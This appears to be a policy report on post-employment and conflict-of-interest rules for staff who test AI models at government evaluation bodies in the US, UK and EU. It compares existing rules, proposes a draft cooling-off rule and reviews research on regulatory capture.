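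AISI could strengthen the rules without a new law by using its testing agreements to bar developers from employing former AISI staff until their department has ruled on the job. A developer that wants a good relationship with AISI would have reason to comply, even if the person it was hiring did not.

The rules for senior officials may change. The Civil Service Commission published a review on 17 November 2026 that recommended ways to modernise them. *Modernising post-government employment rules is long overdue*, a comment published that month by the Institute for Government, a think tank, linked reform to opening up the civil service. AISI's testers also need a decision covering their grades, since most are probably too junior for the Commission to consider.

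### The advice on Rishi Sunak's Anthropic role

Rishi Sunak was prime minister when Britain set up AISI. In 2025 he asked ACOBA about becoming a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. Ministers and officials have separate rules, but the reasoning in ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) would also help a department decide whether a tester may join a developer.

ACOBA concluded that people could not reasonably see Sunak's job with Anthropic as a reward for what he did in office. He had met Anthropic in a round-table discussion in May 2023 and may have come across it at larger events, but the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company.

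His knowledge was a somewhat greater concern. Much of it was out of date because he had been out of office for 14 months, the government had changed and AI had moved on, but ACOBA thought it would be hard to show that all of it was out of date.

The committee worried most about influence. Anthropic had a large interest in British policy, and it thought any contact he initiated with the government would look like lobbying, whatever he intended. He had said the role would be internal and would not involve advice on specific British policies.

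ACOBA therefore let him take the job on five conditions. He must not use privileged information. For two years from his last day in office, he was also to:

- stay out of lobbying and not use his government contacts to help Anthropic;
- give no advice on its bids for government work or its government contracts;
- limit his role to strategy, macroeconomics and geopolitics, away from matters that conflicted with his time as prime minister;
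- not initiate any contact with the government on Anthropic's behalf.

Anthropic agreed in writing to keep his role separate from lobbying and have other staff deal with the government. This was useful because it gave the employer a duty as well. The two years began when he left office in July 2024, so those four conditions expired in July 2026, less than a year after ACOBA gave its advice. As an MP, he was also subject to Parliament's ban on paid lobbying.

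ACOBA was stricter with Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary who had set up AISI. She wanted to advise a communications firm and its clients on online safety and free speech abroad. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) required her to wait until 12 months after leaving office. She had already been out of office for over nine months, so this added less than three. For two years after leaving, she also could not advise the firm on any British policy, including policy on the most advanced AI models, or contact the government on the firm's behalf. ACOBA had more reason for caution than with Anthropic because the firm lobbied the government and ACOBA did not know which clients she would advise.

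The committee would have much more reason to insist on a wait for a tester than in either of these cases. She may have dealt with the developer every week, set a score that helped it and learned a rival's secrets a month before leaving. The technology department told ACOBA that AI had advanced significantly in the nine months since Donelan left. If a tester's knowledge of one model goes out of date that quickly, a year's wait would remove much of its value, though what she knows about the government's test methods may stay useful for longer.

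### The European Union

Under Article 16 of the EU Staff Regulations, former Commission officials must tell the Commission about any job they intend to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work in their last three years and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests, the Commission can impose conditions or forbid it. If it does not notify the official of a decision within 30 working days, the official may take the job. Former senior officials are also, in principle, banned for 12 months from lobbying the Commission about matters they handled in their last three years.

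These powers suit the AI Office better than the American limits do, because the Commission can bar evaluators, even those on temporary contracts, from taking any job with a developer. But the Commission may not use these powers, and it may not be able to check that people comply.

The European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, examined 100 of the Commission's files on such moves and reported in May 2022. She said the Commission should be more willing to forbid jobs temporarily when conditions would not remove the risk or it could not monitor them. She also suggested approving a job only if the new employer agreed to publish the conditions. If the AI Office did this, a rival developer could see that a former tester was barred from certain work and could complain if she did it.

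In 2020 the Ombudsman found that the European Banking Authority should not have let its executive director leave to run a lobby group for financial companies, and that it had failed to withdraw his access to confidential information as soon as it learned of his plans. An evaluation body should therefore cut off access when it learns of a planned move, without waiting for formal notice, even if it expects to approve the move.

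Penalties are also a problem. The Commission can withhold part of a former official's pension for misconduct, but this is a weak deterrent for a 32-year-old engineer who will not draw one for decades.

### The bank examiner rule

A 2004 US law restricts which jobs bank examiners can take after leaving government. Congress passed it after a Senate investigation into Riggs Bank, which had concealed accounts belonging to the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. The government's lead examiner at Riggs had retired and taken a senior job at the bank.

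Under 12 U.S.C. 1820(k), a senior examiner may not take pay as an employee, officer, director or consultant from a bank she examined, or from a company that controls it, for one year after leaving the regulator. The rule applies if she had continuing, broad responsibility for examining that bank for at least two of her last 12 months at the regulator. A regulator can fine someone who breaks the rule, ban her from working in banking for up to five years, or both. The statute set the maximum fine at $250,000, which the regulators adjust for inflation. The head of the agency can waive the one-year restriction by certifying in writing that doing so would not affect the integrity of the agency's supervision.

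The examiner cannot expect to start work at the bank right after giving it a lenient report, but she can immediately join any of the thousands of other banks in the United States.

If copied word for word, the bank rule would miss most AI evaluators, because they don't have broad, continuing responsibility for any one company. A test may take only a few weeks, and a specialist may test the cyber skills of one company's model in March and the biology safeguards of another's in May. The rule would also let someone who had studied company A's unreleased model join company B the next day, while she still remembered A's methods.

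### A rule for AI evaluators

An equivalent for AI could say the following:

1. The rule covers anyone who, in their last 12 months at the body, chose the set-up for a test of a developer's unreleased model, scored it, approved the report or supervised someone who did. Staff who only maintain general software are exempt.
2. A covered person may not accept pay or shares from that developer, or from a company in the same group, until one year after last working on its models. The wait must also last at least six months from the day they leave the body.
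3. They may join another developer immediately, but for the same period must stay off its government tests and any work where the first developer's secrets would help.
4. For two years after leaving, they may not contact the body on a developer's behalf about any test, or help a colleague do so. They may answer testers' factual questions in writing.
5. A developer may not discuss jobs with anyone it knows is testing its models. Before hiring someone who left the body in the past two years, it must get a written ruling from the body's ethics official. It must put the restrictions in the person's contract and confirm each year that both sides have followed them.
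6. The government pays the person's old salary during the wait, less anything they earn elsewhere, unless it can give them suitable work.
7. The head of the body can make exceptions only in writing and must publish the reasons within 30 days. Both the person and the developer can be fined for a breach.

The second clause starts the one-year wait from an evaluator's last work on the developer's models, so she can serve part of it before she leaves her job. This gives her a reason to report job approaches early. If she reports a recruiter's message and steps aside from that work in November, her year starts in November.

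The main drawback is that recruiting becomes harder. A person who tested models from all five of the largest developers could join none of them for a year, which is much harsher than barring an examiner from one bank. The body could reduce this burden by assigning most staff to no more than two developers a year, though a center as small as CAISSI may not have enough specialists. It could also grant exceptions more readily to people who ran only fixed scripts.

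Paying departing evaluators while they wait to join a developer would cost fairly little. If three evaluators left CAISSI each year and each waited nine months on the $195,200 annual salary in IFP's cost model, the total would be about $440,000 a year, or 3% of the center's $15 million budget. The hiring developer could pay an equal fee to the Treasury, but it should not pay the evaluator directly, because she would then receive the developer's money before the wait was over.

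In the United States, Congress would probably have to pass such a rule. CAISI has no clear power to keep paying people after they leave, and a ban found only in an employment contract could fail in court. California, where several leading developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. Britain could do much of this now, since departments can already impose waits and consider paying for them. AISI would mainly need to publish a standard policy and put the developers' duties in its testing agreements. The Commission could use Article 16 in a similar way.

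Evidence from banking and other industries on whether cooling-off rules improve officials' behaviour is relevant to how strict the AI rule should be.

### An evaluator who leaves on 1 March 2027

Suppose an evaluator starts testing A's new model on 12 October 2026. On 9 November, A's recruiter writes to her and she says she is interested. She withdraws from the evaluation that day and maintains general software until 1 March 2027, when she leaves to join A. She manages nobody and is too junior to be covered by the American one-year contact bar. The table shows how the rules would apply to her as an employee of CAISSI, AISI and the AI Office, and then how the two examiner-style rules would apply.

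| Rules | When she can start at A | What she can do there | What she cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Immediately | Work on any model and advise colleagues, even about the test she worked on | Represent A to any federal agency about that test, at any time |
| United Kingdom | When her department approves, perhaps on 1 June 2027 after a three-month wait | Any work the conditions allow | Accept the job without approval, or breach conditions that might run to 1 March 2028 |
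| European Union | When the Commission approves or misses its deadline, unless it forbids the job | Any work the conditions allow | Start without giving notice, or breach a ban or conditions that could last until 1 March 2029 |
| Bank examiner rule, as written | Immediately, because she had no continuing, broad responsibility for A | Any work | Nothing under this rule |
| Draft AI rule | 9 November 2027 | Most work, including on new models | Contact the body about tests for A, or help others do so, until 1 March 2029 |

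If she had been A's lead examiner under the bank rule, she could not have accepted pay from A until 1 March 2028. The draft rule lets her start at A almost four months earlier because she stopped working on its models in November. If she found no other work, the government would pay her about $135,000 for the wait after 1 March 2027.

Under the American rules, if A sent CAISSI a repaired version of the same model in May 2027, she could not join A's call to argue that the repair worked, but she could write notes for the colleague who did. If A submitted a newly trained model in September, she could probably present it to her former team herself. A sensible British department would have barred her from both the call and the presentation, and the draft rule would also stop her from writing the notes.

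In the European case, she would have to notify the Commission by 18 January to be sure of a decision by 1 March, assuming no Commission holidays fell in between. If she waited until she had signed a contract in February, she might have to delay her start at A.

The limits on her would also depend on her rank. If she were a highly paid director of CAISI, she could not ask her old agency for official action on A's behalf until 1 March 2028, even about a new model, though she could still call the NSA about that model. If she were a deputy director at AISI, she would remain under the British rules until 1 March 2029, and her department would publish a summary of its advice.

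If she chose B instead, American law would let her start at once, though she would still have to keep A's secrets. The British rules would still require an application, because she had seen commercially sensitive information about B's competitor. Under the draft rule she could also start on 2 March, but until 9 November she would have to stay off B's government tests and any work where A's secrets would help.

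## Check compliance and judge whether the safeguards work

Suppose the evaluator in that example joins developer A and later drafts its letter arguing for a better score for the model she tested, and a colleague signs it. The draft rule would forbid this, but her old team would probably never find out. Most of the safeguards share this weakness because they restrict things people do in private, such as discussing jobs and trading shares, and those who know about a breach often gain from keeping quiet. An evaluation body therefore needs to know who can investigate, which records would reveal a problem, and whether the rules change behaviour enough to justify the burden they impose.

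### Who can investigate and punish

In the United States, the first people to deal with a possible breach usually work in the same department as the person who may have committed it. Britain and the EU rely even more on the employer.

| Enforcer | Main powers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| US agency ethics officials | Review declarations, advise staff and warn managers | Leave discipline to managers |
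| US Office of Government Ethics (OGE) | Writes ethics rules and reviews each agency's ethics programme | Cannot prosecute |
| Commerce Department's inspector general | Investigates staff, including CAISSI's, and can demand documents | Passes possible crimes to prosecutors |
| US Justice Department | Prosecutes, or seeks civil penalties | Turns down most referrals |
| Head of a British department | Rules on conflicts and new jobs; disciplines staff | Has little hold on people who have left |
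| Civil Service Commission; Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards | Advise on jobs for the most senior officials and for former ministers | Do not handle ordinary testers' cases |
| UK National Audit Office | Examines departments' records and reports to Parliament | Does not punish individuals |
| European Commission | Approves or forbids jobs; disciplines staff | Judges its own employees |
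| European Ombudsman | Inspects the Commission's files and criticises its decisions | Cannot force it to change them |

The director of OGE has a five-year term, according to the Congressional Research Service, but that did not stop President Trump from removing David Huitema in February 2025, less than two months after Huitema started. By July the acting director was Jamieson Greer, who was also the US Trade Representative and so belonged to the cabinet whose ethics OGE oversees. That month the Campaign Legal Center (2025), a watchdog group, asked Greer to investigate whether agencies were illegally withholding ethics documents. It had requested records on 117 officials from ten agencies, and most of its requests had gone unanswered.

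### American enforcement in 2025

Agencies discipline staff far more often than prosecutors charge them. The Office of Government Ethics' *Results from the Annual Agency Ethics Program Questionnaire* reports that 139 agencies took 1,098 disciplinary actions in 2025 for breaches of the ethics regulations. Almost half involved misuse of position. Only 58 concerned impartiality, 22 conflicting financial interests and three job-seeking, although these are the rules that matter most at an evaluation body. People may obey these rules better, but a manager can also spot someone misusing a government car more easily than someone going easy on a future employer.

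Agencies also referred 141 possible violations of the conflict-of-interest laws to the Justice Department. By the end of the year, prosecutors had accepted eight, declined 121 and not yet decided on 12. Dylus-Yukins and Payne (2026), in *The Erosion of Agency Ethics Programs*, put the share declined at 94% and saw it as a sign of waning interest in such cases. Their figure leaves out the undecided cases, and including them lowers the share to 86%.

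The Treasury made 81 of the referrals, and prosecutors declined all but six of them. Other agencies made 60, close to the average of 56 a year under President Biden, and prosecutors declined about three-quarters of those. Most of the jump in refusals therefore came from the Treasury's cases. It is hard to tell whether prosecutors were lax or the cases were weak without knowing what the Treasury referred.

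TRAC's *Official Corruption Prosecutions for October 2025* gives a wider measure, which is also inconclusive. It reports 25.9% fewer official corruption prosecutions that month than a year earlier, but a government shutdown began on 1 October and may explain some of the drop.

Other figures are more concerning. Agencies granted 249 ordinary waivers of section 208, compared with an average of 120 a year from 2021 to 2024. This increase does not prove abuse, but agencies also had fewer officials to check the waivers. Dylus-Yukins and Payne counted 274 fewer full-time ethics officials than the year before.

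Officials faced few consequences for missing or late reports. They failed to file 418 of the 33,301 public financial reports due in 2025, up from 110 in 2024, and agencies reported no non-filers to the attorney general. Excluding special government employees, agencies waived the fee for late public reports 801 times and collected it 205 times. Part-time experts and consultants had one of the worst records, filing 104 of the 142 public reports they owed. CAISSI should note this if it brings in part-time specialists.

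In 28 of the 141 referrals, about one in five, the employee left before the agency decided whether to discipline them. The share could be higher at a body where people stay for only a year or two. An evaluation body should finish its inquiry even after someone leaves, because it may need to recheck that person's scores.

Agencies report these figures, and OGE does not verify them. The figures also cover the whole executive branch, of which CAISI is a tiny part.

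### The ethics programme that covers CAISSI

The Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Review* (2026) of the Commerce Department covers 2025. It has no separate figures for NIST, one of the department's 13 bureaus.

Only 27 of the 40 new staff in the sample filed their confidential forms on time. Ethics officials blamed late notices from the personnel office, among other things, and three of the new staff had started during the shutdown. The ethics office changed senior leadership three times within five months.

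Even if everyone meets the deadlines, a new tester could start and finish a 30-day test of an unreleased model before anyone checked what she owned. A new employee has 30 days to file, and the ethics office then has 60 days to review the form. CAISSI should withhold new testers' access to models until an ethics official has reviewed their forms.

Commerce granted three section 208 waivers in 2025. Where practicable, agencies must consult OGE before granting a waiver. Commerce did so for one waiver, consulted OGE late on another that it granted during the shutdown, and did not consult OGE on the third. The department has since promised to consult OGE earlier.

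Commerce reported no disciplinary action for ethics breaches that year and made one referral to prosecutors. About 15,000 of its staff file confidential forms. In a department that size, the lack of disciplinary action suggests either remarkably good behaviour or weak detection, and the review does not include enough information to tell which.

### What Britain and the EU publish

Britain does not appear to publish a comparable count of breaches by ordinary civil servants. In 2017 the National Audit Office reported that the Cabinet Office was not monitoring how well departments applied the Business Appointment Rules. The problem may now be worse for AISI, because the Cabinet Office writes those rules and has also taken over the government's dealings with the institute. If it becomes the employer of AISI's staff, it will be checking its own decisions. The National Audit Office could examine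 a sample of AISI's cases without waiting for a scandal.

The EU Staff Regulations require the Commission to publish information each year on how it applies the lobbying ban to former senior officials, including a list of cases. Most people who test models for the AI Office are too junior to appear on that list. The Ombudsman's 2022 review of 100 files is a better example to follow because it also covered ordinary staff. Her successor could open a similar inquiry into the AI Office without waiting for a complaint.

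### Records an auditor should request

American agencies' ethics reports are a useful starting point because they are public. For example, the Department of Health and Human Services reported in the Office of Government Ethics' *2025 Agency Ethics Program Questionnaire* that its chief ethics post was vacant. It had granted four ordinary waivers and all 102 of the government's waivers for advisory committee members. Its senior staff had filed 299 notices of talks about future jobs or of related recusals.

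An auditor of an evaluation body should request similar records and compare them with the body's own test files.

| Record | What to compare it with | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal log | Past employers, test rosters and access logs | Few or no entries; a recused person opening test files |
| Waivers and authorisations | The date work began | Approval after the work started; identical reasons in every case |
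| Financial declarations | The date of first access to a model | Access before review; no update after a developer lists its shares |
| Notices of job talks | Departures | People joining developers without having filed one |
| Exits by destination | Tests each person worked on in the last year | Several moves to one developer soon after favourable reports |
| Draft and final scores | Contact with the developer | Late changes that mostly favour the developer |
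| Salaries | The pay threshold for the one-year contact bar | A cluster just below it |

A short recusal log can be a worse sign than a long one. In the earlier example of a 12-person team comparing models from developers A and B, seven members had left one of those developers within the past year. The log for that test should contain seven recusals, minus any that an official had lifted. If it contained only one, the auditor should interview the other six people.

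Departures need more careful interpretation, since three of four departing testers might join the same developer simply because it is hiring the most people. The auditor should look at what each tester did in their last months at the body, and whether a colleague would have scored the same results differently.

The auditor can also ask for records of contact with staff after they leave. Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* reports that former staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed 789 notices in five years that they intended to represent companies before the agency, some within days of leaving. An evaluation body could require the same notice from former testers and publish it.

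### Patent examiners and their future employers

The value of these safeguards depends on how much the hope of a future job changes officials' decisions. The most detailed evidence comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, which belongs to the same department as CAISI. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many later join the law firms that file the applications.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million patent applications decided between 2001 and 2016 to the examiners who handled them and to the firms that later hired examiners. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist group, so an examiner could not easily help a firm by picking its strongest applications. The researchers also compared each examiner's decisions on different firms, which rules out the possibility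 that the examiners who left were simply more generous to everyone.

Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points when the average grant rate was 63%. They also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in their future employer's postal district, which suggests they were trying to please several possible employers. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.

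Later patents also cited the extra patents 21% to 27% less often, which is a rough sign that these inventions mattered less.

Some features of a patent examiner's job resemble AI testing. Even junior examiners had a lot of discretion, because their supervisors were busy and mostly approved whatever they submitted. The law firm's name was on the cover sheet of each decision. Private firms also paid more, though the gap was small by AI standards. After two years an examiner earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while patent lawyers could start at up to $160,000.

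The study is limited because the examiners were helping law firms, not the inventors whose products they judged. It also can't show whether anyone made a deal, since an unspoken understanding would leave the same pattern. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results do not by themselves justify cooling-off periods, which might discourage good people from taking the job or remove a reason to work hard.

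The cover sheet suggests a cheaper remedy of hiding the developer's name from whoever scores the answers. This will not always work, because an experienced tester may recognise a model from its style.

### Looking for the same bias in AI tests

An evaluation body could not repeat this study on itself because it would have too few evaluations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.5 percentage points, it would need nearly 500 pass-or-fail verdicts on its staff's future employers and as many on other developers. CAISSI had completed a little over 40 evaluations by May 2026.

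It could instead check individual judgements within a test. Suppose an evaluator marked 300 model answers and then joined the developer. A colleague who does not know the original marks could mark 60 of them again. If the two disagreed on 15 answers, and the departing evaluator had given the developer the better mark on 12 of those, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about one time in 28. That would justify marking the other 240 again, but it would not prove bad faith, since some people are more lenient markers. Marking her earlier work on other developers' models again would help distinguish leniency from bad faith.

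### Lawyers and rating analysts

The patent results do not hold everywhere. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and Shivaram Rajgopal, 2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers across 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured their toughness by, for example, whether the case named the company's chief executive and how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered. Lawyers who went on to firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been tougher. It did find some signs of leniency among lawyers who joined firms in Washington.

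This is encouraging, but talented lawyers may both win more cases and get better job offers. Tabakovic and Wollmann also point out that the result does not show how lawyers treated any particular defendant. A lawyer could be tough in general and still go easy on one company.

Credit rating analysts are closer to AI evaluators in one respect, because they sometimes join companies they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. The analysts gave their future employers higher ratings before they moved, but did not do so for other companies they rated. The effect was modest, at about a tenth of a standard deviation in ratings. These analysts worked for private companies, so the results may not carry over to government staff.

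Their method would suit evaluation bodies. When CAISSI and AISI test the same model with the same settings, their scores can be compared. If one body's scores for a developer rise gradually in the months before its lead tester joins that developer, and the other body's do not, someone should check the transcripts.

### Why the studies disagree

An official who wants a job can impress an employer with favours or with skill. Favours work best when nobody else notices them. A patent examiner who accepts a slightly broad claim gives the law firm what it wanted and leaves little for a supervisor to object to. SEC lawyers fight their cases in public against opposing counsel, and a firm that defends clients against the SEC wants people who know how to win, so being lenient would make an SEC lawyer less attractive to that firm.

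CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) similarly argues that the effects vary by agency.

The revolving door could make testers more rigorous in some parts of AI testing and more lenient in others. Developers hire people to attack their own models, so a tester who finds an ingenious way round a developer's safeguards may impress that developer more than one who finds nothing. But somebody also has to decide when to stop searching, whether a weakness is serious, and how to word the summary. A favour in these decisions could save the developer weeks of delay, and few people would see it. Conflict-of-interest safeguards should therefore concentrate on these decisions, and the person who led the attacks should not decide alone how alarming the results are.

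### Staff who stay below a pay threshold

Rules can also have unintended effects on behaviour. The American one-year ban on contacting a former agency applies mainly to staff whose basic pay reaches a threshold. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao used federal payroll records to look for staff who avoided the ban by earning slightly less than that threshold.

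The study found an unusual cluster of salaries just below the threshold. In the agencies where the pattern was strongest, which had broad powers over well-paid industries, it estimated that about a third of the staff concerned gave up around 5% of the pay they could have earned. At the 2026 threshold of about $197,000, that is roughly $10,000 a year. This is good evidence that officials value their freedom to take certain jobs, because they gave up pay to keep it, but weaker evidence on whether they also do their work differently.

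If Congress let CAISSI pay more, a researcher there could ask for $196,000 instead of $200,000 and escape the ban. A rule based on what someone tested would be harder to avoid than one based on salary.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosing a conflict can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked students to guess the value of coins in a jar. The students saw the jar briefly from a distance and received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the student's guess was accurate, while others earned more if it was too high. Only some of the students advised by the second group knew about this incentive.

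Advisers with a reason to be accurate suggested an average jar value of about $16, compared with about $20 from advisers with a hidden conflict and $24 from those whose conflict was disclosed. Listeners who knew of the conflict did not discount the advice enough. They guessed about $18, compared with $17 when the conflict was hidden and $14 when there was none. The real average was about $18, so their guesses were close, but only because people tended to guess too low. On jars worth less than that, disclosure made it easier for advisers to push listeners' guesses too high.

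The researchers suggested two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, or they may feel that biased advice is acceptable once the listener has been warned.

The experiment was artificial, because students gave advice to strangers for small sums and had no reputation to protect. It also differs from the case of an evaluator who files a declaration with an ethics official, because the official can take her off the test. The experiment is more relevant to a report that merely mentions that two of its authors used to work for the developer, since readers don't know how much to discount the score. The body should use the declaration to change who does the work, and treat the note to readers as an extra.

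Disclosure can still be useful when people can choose whether to have a conflict. In later experiments, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers were more likely to avoid conflicts if they would have to disclose them. That supports asking recruits about their shares before they start, while they can still sell them.

### What strict rules cost in recruits

According to The New York Times, AISI caps pay at about $195,000 for most staff, and some who accept it call the job a government "tour of duty". They probably expect to leave, so a limit on their next job is a large part of what AISI asks of them.

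The cost of waiting varies widely. If two testers must each wait a year on their old AISI pay, the one with an offer of $2 million a year loses about $1.8 million, while the one with an offer of $300,000 loses about $105,000. A uniform rule therefore most strongly deters the specialists whom developers want most. They also have the strongest reason to please a developer, so exempting them would defeat the rule's purpose.

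Nobody yet knows how many recruits a one-year wait would deter. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (2026) followed 27 former officials and found that their time in government mostly reinforced their existing careers instead of redirecting them. Greg Barbaccia fits this pattern. He left his post as federal chief information officer in July 2026 to return to the software company Palantir, according to *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026).

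If testers behave the same way, the body can learn a lot about where they will go next from where they worked before. It should pay particular attention to people who might return to a developer. But 27 is a small number, and chief AI officers mostly oversee how their own agencies use AI and do not normally score developers' unreleased models.

There is even less evidence on evaluation staff. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) covers a group of political and other officials, not testers specifically. Individual moves, such as Elizabeth Kelly's to Anthropic, show that people do go from these bodies to developers, but not how often, because testers who stay or leave for a university rarely make the news.

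Each body could fill this gap with a short annual table of how many testers left and how many went to developers, universities, other government jobs and elsewhere. A very small body could combine several years to avoid identifying anyone. Each body should also ask candidates who turn down an offer whether the reason was pay, the share ban or the limits on later jobs. After two or three years, it would have a much better idea of which rule was putting candidates off.

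Insecure jobs make cooling-off periods harder on staff. Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* reports that many recently hired AI specialists were still on probation when mass dismissals began in February 2025, which made them easy to remove. Someone who loses her job after six months and then cannot join a developer for a year would face a heavy restriction after a short time in public service. The body should consider shortening her wait if she saw little sensitive information.

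### Matching the limits to the role

The evidence supports strict limits for people whose judgement can change a result without anyone noticing, and lighter limits for everyone else. Seniority is a poor guide to who needs the strict limits. Xander Davies, who leads an AISI team that attacks models' safeguards, was 25 when The New York Times visited in May 2026, yet many officials twice his age have less influence over what a developer must fix. Shortly before the visit, his team had got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

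| Role | Seniority | Access | Discretion | Suitable limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | High | Results for every developer | Decides what to test and publish | Share ban; one-year wait before joining any developer whose tests they approved |
| Lead evaluator | Often junior | Unreleased models and full results | Chooses set-ups, scores and when to stop | Share ban; one-year paid wait for developers tested; second marking of some scores |
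| Operator of fixed scripts | Junior | Unreleased models | Little | Share ban; notice of job talks; a short wait or none |
| Builder of general software | Any | No unreleased models or results | Little over any one result | Ordinary rules |
| Outside specialist | Often senior | Selected questions and answers | Advises but does not set the score | Full declaration; no work on clients' models or their close rivals' |

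People often move between these roles at a small body. An engineer who maintains software in March may choose the settings for a test in May because a colleague is ill. The limits should depend on the work she actually did, so the body needs to record who made each important decision in a test. An auditor could also use this record to find which scores to check when somebody leaves to work for a developer.
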